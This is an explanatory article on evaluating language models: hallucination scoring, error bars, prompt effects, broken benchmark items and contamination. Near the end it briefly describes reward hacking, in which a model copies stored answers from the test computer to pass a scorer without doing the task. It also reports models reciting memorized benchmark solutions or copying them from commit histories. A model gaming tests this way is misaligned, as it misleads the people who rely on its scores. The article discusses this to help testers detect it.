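The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and runs from −100 to 100.

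The net score changes what a model gains by guessing. Say a model has a probability *p* of being right. If the test counts only correct answers, guessing earns *p* on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing never hurts. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this kind of grading encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. Under the net score, a guess earns

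$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. A model that is less than half sure does better to decline.

Hallucination rates varied widely among the leading models in autumn 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

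GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked second on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Avoiding hallucination makes up only 5% of the index, so the 48-point difference in hallucination rate between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon lowers Astra's total by only 2.4 points, less than the 5 points it had gained on its predecessor. Someone who chose by the total could easily buy one of the best-informed models available without noticing that it usually answers wrongly when it doesn't know.

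A hallucination rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. The table below shows what happens to 100 questions. Where the company's pages give only two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, the third is calculated from the two formulas above. Rounding can put a row off by one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
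| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was the second highest, so it must lie between Fable 5.2's 79 and Opus 5.5's 65, which means Astra gave 12 to 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 has both the best net score in the table and the worst hallucination rate. It answers so many questions correctly that few are left to get wrong, but it gets more than half of those wrong instead of declining.

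Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 67 to about 54. The two tie when a wrong answer cancels out about three right ones, because 79 − 3 × 12 and 58 − 3 × 5 are both 43. Fable 5.2 is the obvious choice for a quiz app. A pharmacy would probably weigh a wrong answer as well over three right ones, so it should prefer one of the Gemini models.

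A low rate proves little without the accuracy next to it. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the list at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless.

The rate also depends on the effort setting, so findings about guessing have to include it. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also worthwhile. On the older version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Developers can evidently change this behaviour without making a model less knowledgeable, so the rise to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra is worth investigating. The two test versions are not strictly comparable, but GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% on the current one.

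The next step is to narrow by field, since the company publishes net scores for each of the six fields and, within software engineering, for each programming language. Narrowing to single topics is riskier. If the 3,000 questions were spread evenly over 42 topics, each topic would have about 71. A model with 60% accuracy would fail to answer about 28 of them correctly, and the topic's hallucination rate is calculated from only those 28. Its standard error is around 9 points, so the difference between a rate of 60% in tax law and 45% in contract law may be due to chance.

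AA-Omniscience also doesn't distinguish guesses from false beliefs. A model that learned a wrong date from a bad website may be as confident about it as about a correct one, but its answer is counted the same way as a guess. A developer would correct the training data to fix a false belief, but would train the model to admit doubt to reduce guessing.

The procedure also calls for another suite that tests the ability differently. Harvey LAB-AA could serve this purpose. It has 120 private legal tasks in 24 areas of practice. Its grading checks everything the model writes against the source documents, and work with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. The abilities differ somewhat, because AA-Omniscience tests whether a model declines to answer when it can't recall a fact, while Harvey LAB-AA tests whether it sticks to the documents it is given. A model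 that failed both would have a broad tendency to make unsupported claims. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed only AA-Omniscience, the failure would matter less to a law firm that always supplies the documents.

### When suites disagree about the same weakness

The choice of suite can affect whether a model's weakness in a language shows up. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) compares static benchmarks, which have fixed questions, with functional ones, which generate questions from templates and use a program to work out the correct result. In a school maths template, for instance, the number of apples and the buyer's name both vary, but only the number should change the answer. For instruction following, the program checks whether the reply followed a rule, such as how it should begin or end.

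The researchers machine-translated 100 maths templates and 541 instruction prompts from English into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba, and at least two native speakers per language checked the results. The checkers found that prompts with rules about capital letters made no sense in Arabic and Hindi, which have none. The researchers dropped these prompts in every language, which left 371 instruction prompts.

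Aya-expanse-32B is a model that Cohere markets for its multilingual ability. Across English, Spanish and French, the gap between its best and worst language averaged 5.89 points on static tests of knowledge, reading and maths, but was 25.88 points on instruction following. A company that looked only at the static tests would have expected the model to serve its French customers nearly as well as its English ones.

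Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a similar pattern, with a gap of 3 points on reading, 4.78 on general knowledge and 31 on instruction following. In mathematics, however, its gap was 14.4 points on the static test and only 8.6 on the functional one, so generated questions don't always expose a bigger weakness.

The mathematics result also suggests that the 25.88 gap has more to do with instruction following than with the use of templates. Between the static tests and the instruction-following test, the researchers changed both the ability being tested and the way the questions were produced. The two maths tests come closest to holding the ability constant, and there the functional test did not find a larger gap. That comparison is fairly noisy, though, with 250 questions per language in the static test and 500 in the functional one, so the difference between 14.4 and 8.6 could be partly chance.

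Adding languages with less training data can reverse the result again. With these included, the instruction test tended to show smaller gaps than the static reading test. A tester who reports a "language gap" therefore has to say which languages and which ability were tested.

Functional tests also make it easier to narrow down where a model fails, because each question belongs to a known template or type of instruction. In Yoruba, the models failed completely on rules about how to start or end a reply. In maths, a template that needs reasoning about probability got the lowest scores across models and languages. These findings are nearly specific enough to act on. Ojewale and colleagues warn that machine translation may have introduced errors, especially in Yoruba, so a complete failure there is also a reason to check the prompts.

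### Sorting questions by label

Many suites have no such templates, so a tester who wants a profile has to sort the questions first. BenchHub, described in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), does this for existing benchmarks. It pools 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages and labels each question by subject, by skill (knowledge, reasoning or values) and by whether it depends on a particular culture. A small language model trained to assign these labels got 87% of the subjects and 97% of the skills right on validation questions.

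The team then tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 33,000 English questions. For each pair of models whose total scores were within 5 points of each other, they calculated a profile gap, the average size of the difference between the two models' scores across categories. If one model scores 6 points higher in half of the categories and 6 points lower in the other half, the totals are equal and the profile gap is 6.

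Half of these pairs had totals within 1.24 points of each other, which most people would call a tie. The median profile gap was 4.70 points across subjects and 5.02 across skills. Chance explains little of these gaps, because each subject has over 5,000 questions on average. Labelling errors probably make the gaps look smaller than they are, because they mix questions from different subjects.

Rankings also changed, with 29.5% of model pairs swapping places between science questions and questions on art and sport. The typical model ranked 5 places higher in its best subject than in its worst, in a ranking of 15. The differences are modest, though. A gap of 5 points in a subject might matter a lot in a hospital but hardly at all in a general chatbot.

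BenchHub can only sort existing questions, and some subjects have very few. The alternative is to list abilities and write questions for each. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) use textbooks to do this in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. The parts of a book become areas and its chapters become competencies. An expert spends a few hours tidying the list, then Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checks them.

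The drafting model first builds a chain of reasoning steps that uses ideas from the chapter, then writes a multiple-choice question that the chain answers. The checking model can check the steps one at a time, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The team made three benchmarks this way, in machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, and kept only hard questions because models scored nearly the same on the easier ones.

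Every question belongs to a chapter, so the results can be broken down by chapter. A developer could learn that a model handles bond pricing well but struggles with capital structure. These two topics have about the same number of questions, whereas questions in older finance and machine learning benchmarks cluster on some competencies and miss others. Islam and colleagues tested 12 models and found differences between them that the existing benchmarks did not show.

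Experts spent 118 hours checking samples of the questions. In a random tenth of each benchmark, they found wrong stored answers in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance ones. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The low error rates are reassuring, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the questions and were also among the 12 models tested. A model may find questions easier if it helped write them, or share a blind spot with the other model that did, so a tester should be careful about where these two rank. The method also depends on a good textbook, so it suits corporate finance better than, say, handling an angry customer.

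### Whether a suite measures what its name promises

All of this assumes that a suite tests the skill it is named for, which BenchHub's labels give some reason to doubt. About 65% of the English questions fell outside the subjects that their benchmarks advertise. ToolBench, whose name suggests a test of using software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball teams. Benchmarks with similar names can also cover different subjects. The English MMLU leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are on science and technology, so a model that scores lower on the Korean version may be weaker in science rather than in Korean.

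Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 expert reviewers. It found recurring problems in the benchmarks' definitions of what they measured, their choice of tasks and their scoring. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

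About a quarter of the benchmarks they examined reused material that was easy to get. One of their examples is problems from school competitions that ban calculators, which use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark made from those problems measures little of how a model handles awkward numbers, even if it is labelled a test of "mathematical reasoning". A tester who ruled out arithmetic as a weakness because of a good score there would be making a mistake. Comparing the model with others wouldn't reveal it, because every model would have faced the same easy numbers.

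Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tested which of ten abilities a benchmark score depends on by disabling parts of the models. For each ability, they used gradients, which measure how much a small change to each of a model's internal numbers would affect its performance, to find the numbers that matter most. Then they switched those numbers off, a technique called ablation, and ran the benchmark again. The benchmark depends on the ability if the score collapses, but not if it hardly moves.

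One study profiled ten well-known benchmarks with three models. Most of the benchmarks drew on several abilities at once, and datasets with similar labels drew on different mixtures. Two suites labelled "reasoning" may therefore disagree without either being faulty. Suites with different labels may also agree because both depend on an ability that neither label mentions.

Ablation may damage other abilities besides the one being tested, because the internal numbers it switches off can serve several. Three models are too few to show that a benchmark draws on the same mixture of abilities in every model. Ablation also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

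A tester without that access can instead remove the difficulty that the suite is meant to test. For model A, the tester would rerun the long-document questions it got wrong, supplying only the pages that contain the answer. If the model then gets most of them right, the suite was testing its ability to handle long documents, as the name suggests. If it still gets them wrong, the problem was something other than length.

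## Checking that a low score is a real weakness

A model can score badly on a set of contract-law questions and still be good at contract law. The test may contain an unlucky selection of questions, the harness may have parsed the model's answers incorrectly, or the answer key may be wrong. A developer who doesn't check for these problems can spend weeks training the model to fix a weakness it doesn't have. The first thing to check is whether the low score is due to chance, because testers can often do this without running the model again.

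### Chance and the standard error

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions that someone could have asked. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the tester drew another sample of the same size. When each item scores 0 or 1, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of items. A score of 60% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.5 points. The usual 95% range runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 53% to 67%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

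The formula is much older than language models, but testers rarely used it on them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply it and several related methods to language-model tests, including when comparing two models.

Here is an invented example. A developer's old version scores 66% on 200 contract-law questions, and the new version scores 60%. If all the developer has is the two totals, the standard error of the gap combines the two separate ones:

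$$SE_{gap} = \sqrt{SE_{old}^2 + SE_{new}^2} = \sqrt{3.35^2 + 3.46^2} \approx 4.8 \text{ points}$$

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *z* = 6 / 4.8 ≈ 1.25. A gap is usually called significant when *z* is above 1.96, which happens about 5% of the time if the models are equally good. Equally good models would differ by 6 points or more about one time in five, so the totals are weak evidence that the new version is worse.

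Both versions answered the same questions, though, and the developer can compare them question by question. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help to tell the versions apart. Here are two ways the 200 questions could produce the same totals:

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 102 | 118 |
| Only the old version right | 30 | 14 |
| Only the new version right | 18 | 2 |
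| Both wrong | 50 | 66 |
| **Gap** | **6 points** | **6 points** |
| ***z*, paired** | **1.7** | **3.1** |

The paired standard error comes from the differences *d<sub>i</sub>*, which are 1 when only the old version is right, −1 when only the new one is, and 0 otherwise:

$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

The standard error of the difference between the two versions' scores is 3.4 points in the first column and 2.0 in the second. The questions that only one version fails split 30 to 18 in the first column, which could still be luck, and 14 to 2 in the second, which would rarely happen by chance. The second column is probably closer to what a developer sees after light retraining, because the two versions will mostly fail on the same questions.

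The paired method needs each model's result on every question. Many leaderboards don't publish these results, but they are worth asking for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wang in which paired analysis was up to several times more powerful. The gain can also be small. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions and found the same number of significant pairwise gaps, 5 out of 15, with and without pairing.

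### Related questions and repeated runs

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 law questions consist of 20 questions on each of 10 contracts. A model that misreads a contract will probably get many of its 20 questions wrong. In the extreme case, where the model gets either all or none of the questions on each contract right, the test has only 10 independent observations, and the standard error at 60% is 15 points instead of 3.5.

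Miller's clustered standard error covers everything between these extremes:

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^{2}}$$

For each contract *c*, the clustered standard error formula adds up how far the score on each question *i* is above or below the average, then squares the sum. Good and bad results within a contract cancel out, while results that move together add up and make the standard error larger. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the simple one. On RACE-H, which asks 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%.

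Error bars often seem to be wrong. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a gap with a reported *z* of 2 has a true *z* between 0.8 and 1.2.

Variation between runs can also look like a difference in ability. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, tested how well models write instructions for particle-physics software. They ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, five times on the same 28 tasks with the same settings, and it passed between 13 (46%) and 16 (57%). Someone who saw only the lowest and highest scores, without knowing they came from the same model, would probably conclude that one model was better than the other. Across ten models, the result changed between pass and fail at least once for 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task.

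Reruns show only part of the uncertainty. The pass counts in that experiment had an average standard deviation of 0.94 tasks, or 3.4 points. The simple formula gives 9.4 points for a model that passes 14 of 28, because it also allows for another 28 tasks being easier or harder. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

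A claim that a model is weak at contract law is about contract-law questions in general, so it needs the wider error bar. The narrower one suits a more limited claim, such as that an update changed the results on these 200 items.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of the noise, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

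Miller advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero as a way to get stable results without repeated runs. At temperature zero, the model may always get a question right that it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to answer correctly 40% of the time. Its replies to each question vary less, but scores differ more between questions, and repeated runs cannot average out those differences. The test also measures a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

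It is best to work out before testing whether there are enough questions to show the weakness. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. With 198 questions, the smallest difference a tester could detect that reliably is 13.2 points with one answer to each question, or 7.5 points with ten. A real 6-point drop on the 200 law questions would therefore often go unnoticed, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model is fine.

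NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

### Scanning many subscores

Searching for weaknesses means looking at many results at once, which makes false alarms very likely. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its predecessor on 40 independent subscores, and the tester checks each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is

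$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

and the tester should expect two. Real subscores are often related to each other, which lowers the chance somewhat. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% if the tests had been independent and the 5% that most readers would assume.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 subscores, each one has to be significant at the 0.125% level, which requires a *z* of about 3.2. The contract-law drop with the 14 to 2 split has a *z* of 3.1, so it falls just below that threshold if the developer found it by scanning 40 subjects. Holm's version is a little less strict. It tests the most extreme result at the threshold for 40 tests, the next at the threshold for 39, and so on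 until one fails. In the comparison of six open models, 3 of the 5 significant gaps stayed significant under both corrections, though one of those 3 was just short of significance under another reasonable method.

Corrections like these prevent false alarms but hide some real weaknesses. A developer looking for things to fix can do better by using the 40 subscores only to pick candidates, then testing each candidate on fresh questions. If contract law is the only candidate, there is only one test, so a *z* of 1.96 is enough.

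Counting benchmark wins is an unreliable way to compare models. In an invented example from Miller, a model called Galleon leads another called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual one. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, the coding test has 164, and the multilingual test has 250, each translated into several languages. When the models' scores are paired by question and translations of the same question are clustered, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant.

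### Prompts, answer formats and length limits

A gap too large to be chance may still come from how the tester ran the model. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examines this by changing the prompts while keeping the questions and software the same. Manik and Wang tested seven open models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba on school science, two sets of mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each model got three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with a request to reason step by step, and the question with both that request and worked examples.

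Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1% and 4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, depending on the prompt. The scoring software could not extract a final answer from 96 to 98% of its replies. Manik and Wang then used a more lenient program that searches the whole reply for a likely answer, and the model scored 45 to 51%. On the science questions, the lenient program raised the score for the plain prompt from 30% to 85%.

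The length limit probably contributed to the low score. Manik and Wang allowed 512 tokens for each GSM8K answer, and the model's replies averaged about 2,000 characters, which is roughly what 512 tokens hold, so many may have been cut off mid-reasoning. The lenient scores don't measure the model's true ability either, because a parser can pick up a correct number by luck and can't find an answer the model never reached. Rerunning the test with a higher token limit would be more informative.

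It would be wrong to report that the model cannot do school maths, but it could be true and important that it often gives no usable answer within 512 tokens. A company whose software reads only the last line of each reply would have the same problem, though a student reading the whole reply might not mind.

The wording of a prompt can matter almost as much. In a separate experiment, four of the models averaged 58% on 500 science questions when the prompt included instructions to reason step by step but return only the answer. They averaged 89% when the prompt allowed a few short steps, with the answer on a separate last line.

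Prompts also change which model comes out ahead. These are the weighted scores of two Google models over the four tests:

| Prompt | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with worked examples | 69.9% | 75.8% |

The larger model wins with the first prompt, a plain question, and loses with the other two. It trails by 6 points with worked examples, so a tester who used only that prompt would see a weakness. The full ranking of the seven models changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.93 or more between any two prompts. When these two models are compared using each one's best prompt, the larger leads by 1.8 points, which is not significant even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

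The study's original setup mistakenly made option A the correct answer to all 500 TruthfulQA questions, which inflated Phi-4-Reasoning's score to between 99.6% and 100% on a sample of them. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options, the model scored at most 10%, while always choosing A would have scored 23.8%. A score that far below blind guessing is a reason to read the raw replies, since a model that knows nothing should still get some answers right by luck.

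HEPToolBench shows how much the required output format can matter. Singh and Vempati gave 42 model setups the same five physics requests in two forms. In one, the model wrote the commands for the physics software. In the other, it filled in named fields such as the beam energy, and ordinary software turned them into commands. The models passed 21 of 210 attempts when they wrote the commands and 159 of 210 when they filled in the fields. Across all the tasks that required commands, 302 of the 306 failures had a syntax or format error, and the other four had only physics errors.

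The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the forms with named fields also spell out what information the model has to provide, and their scoring ignored the markers that models often put around code. In a sample of 17 setups, ignoring these markers in both forms raised the other form from 2 to 11 passes out of 85, still far below the 72 passes with named fields. A laboratory would therefore be better off changing its software interface than teaching the model more physics.

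To check the settings behind a low score, a tester can follow a short routine:

1. Read 20 or so of the failed replies in full, and count how many have no final answer or have a correct one in the wrong format.
2. Rerun the items with a higher length limit and at least one other reasonable prompt.
3. Score the old and new replies with both a strict and a lenient parser.
4. Do the same for the comparison model, so that it gets the same benefit.

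If the gap survives, the settings are probably not the cause. If it disappears under one of them, that setting belongs in the finding.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct work

Even with a good harness, a model can score low because an item marks correct answers as wrong. HEPToolBench originally had two such scoring rules. One required the model to save its results in a directory whose name the prompt never mentioned. None of the 42 setups passed this task, and four did once Singh and Vempati removed the requirement. The other rule required two unstated commands, but no setup passed even after they removed it, so the task was hard for other reasons and the faulty rule alone did not explain the failures.

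The best-known case involves SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the report. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding benchmark in model announcements.

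By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. One possible reason was that the remaining problems were too hard for the models. To check, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Another team verified any fault the engineers reported.

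The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One bug report asks a tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the report didn't ask for. In one problem, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The model sees the report on only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
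- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model could therefore lose up to 16 points for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the best score of 80.9% left only 19 points to gain. The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI reviewed, which o3 often failed, so faults are probably more common among them than across all 500.

Some models passed the faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

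OpenAI then tested systematically for this kind of memorization. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each problem, and up to 15 turns to try to draw the details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For the strongest cases, a judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from another problem, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third from its identification number alone. All three models had evidently seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training.

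Hidden requirements and recalled solutions together are especially misleading when looking for weaknesses. A model that has never seen the solutions fails the `edit_only` task and looks weaker at programming than a model that remembers them, although it may be the better programmer. A low score on a public test can therefore reflect other models' exposure to the test, which testers have to check separately.

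### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks from the data company Scale AI. Top scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending it, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran tests and read the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

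The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Narrow tests and missing requirements were again common, and some prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

Other tasks had the opposite fault: their tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Models also seem to have passed many faulty tasks. The top score was 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those points must have come from broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some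 models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. Faulty tasks can therefore hide a model's real weakness or make a model look weak when it isn't.

Benchmarks written by experts can also contain such errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the results. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

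Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relays Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that scores rose after the correction and the ranking of models stayed similar. For example, GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Those two scores come from different times and sources, so the errors may not explain the whole rise. The model solved about a dozen more problems, and Epoch AI corrected only 12 in that tier. For the errors to explain the whole rise, the model would have had to go from failing to passing on practically every corrected problem.

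A benchmark with errors in two-fifths of its problems can still rank models correctly if the errors lower all their scores about equally, but it cannot establish that a model "fails 65% of research-level problems", which is the kind of finding a search for weaknesses should produce.

### Checking the items behind a finding

A tester rarely has the budget for a full audit, but confirming one weakness takes much less. In the contract-law example with few disagreements, the whole gap comes from the 14 questions that only the old version got right and the 2 that only the new one did. A lawyer could check those 16 questions in an afternoon. Suppose 7 of the 14 turn out to have wrong stored answers, and the tester drops them. The gap then shrinks from 6 points to 2.6, and *z* falls from 3.1 to 1.7, which is much weaker evidence that the new version is worse.

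For each question, the lawyer should write an answer before looking at the stored one, then check that the prompt states everything the scoring rule requires. It also helps if the lawyer doesn't know which version answered correctly, because they might otherwise find fault mainly with the questions the new version failed.

Estimating the new version's actual failure rate takes more work, because the questions that both versions failed or both passed now matter too. Auditing only failures will mostly reveal reasons to raise the score and miss tests that accept incomplete work. Checking a random sample of passes as well guards against this.

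Results from many models can show which questions to check first. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass may well have a wrong answer in the answer key. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work by Keller and colleagues, recommends estimating each question's difficulty from all the models' results to find suspicious ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, how difficult the questions were for 22 models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. That could mean that models and people find different things hard, or that the writers' labels are wrong, and a person has to read the questions to find out which.

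### Audit trails

Testers would not have to repeat this work if benchmark owners published what they found. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would come with the score and tell readers:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which details the tests require without saying so;
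- what the owners did to keep the items out of training data;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, without saying what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

Ganhotra thinks neither of OpenAI's audits meets this standard, because the company published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. A developer whose model fails 150 tasks on SWE-bench Pro therefore knows that many of them are probably broken but not which ones, and has to audit them again.

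The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults that Epoch AI found in January 2026. One was in the grading software, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers and list the models that had been right. The other was in the wording of a problem, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two setups of GPT-5.2 solved it.

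Publishing a detailed account of a fault in a private benchmark item can reveal the question. The benchmark's owner can still publish a list of item numbers with the type of fault and its effect on each model's score. Revealing questions is hardly a concern for SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro, because their tasks are already online.

A tester who reports a weakness should record the model's replies, the test settings, how many subscores they examined before this one stood out, and which items they dropped and why. Another developer can then put a disputed question back and see whether the weakness is still there.

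## Checking that a high score is not hiding a weakness

Testers looking for weaknesses tend to study low scores and leave high ones alone. But a misleading high score usually does more harm than a misleading low one, because testers stop looking and users find the weakness later.

Suppose a model answers 39 of 40 questions about overnight trains correctly. It may really have learned to add times across midnight. But in this invented example, it could also have earned the score without that skill:

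- Its training data contained the 40 questions and their answers, which is contamination. If the tester changes a departure from 22:40 to 22:50, the model may still give the old arrival time.
- Its developer trained it on thousands of home-made questions in the same format, which is benchmark-specific tuning. It copes with 22:50 but may fail when a passenger asks about a night ferry in an ordinary sentence.
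- It found the stored answers in a folder on the test computer and copied them. It passed the scorer without doing the task, which researchers often call reward hacking.

Testers don't have time to check every high score, but they can use residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) to decide where to start. If a model does far better on one benchmark than its other results predict, the model may be specialized in that area, or something may be wrong with the score. This method fails when many scores are inflated. If leaked answers add 30 points to each of 4 benchmarks out of 20, the model's average rises by 6 points. Accurate scores on the other 16 then look low for a model of that level, and the tester would mistakenly look for weaknesses there.

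### Catching a model that recites the test

Most tests for contamination give indirect evidence. For example, they may check whether a model finds the test questions unusually predictable, or whether it can complete a question after seeing the first half. But some questions are predictable even to a model that has never seen them, and the first half of a question makes the rest much easier to guess. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe that gives the model no part of the item it is supposed to recite.

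The probe works on base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as chatbots. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a new question, and cut off the output once it has answered. Qin and colleagues instead let the model keep writing up to a length limit. A base model will normally make up more questions in the same style, but some of these models wrote out real questions from the same test.

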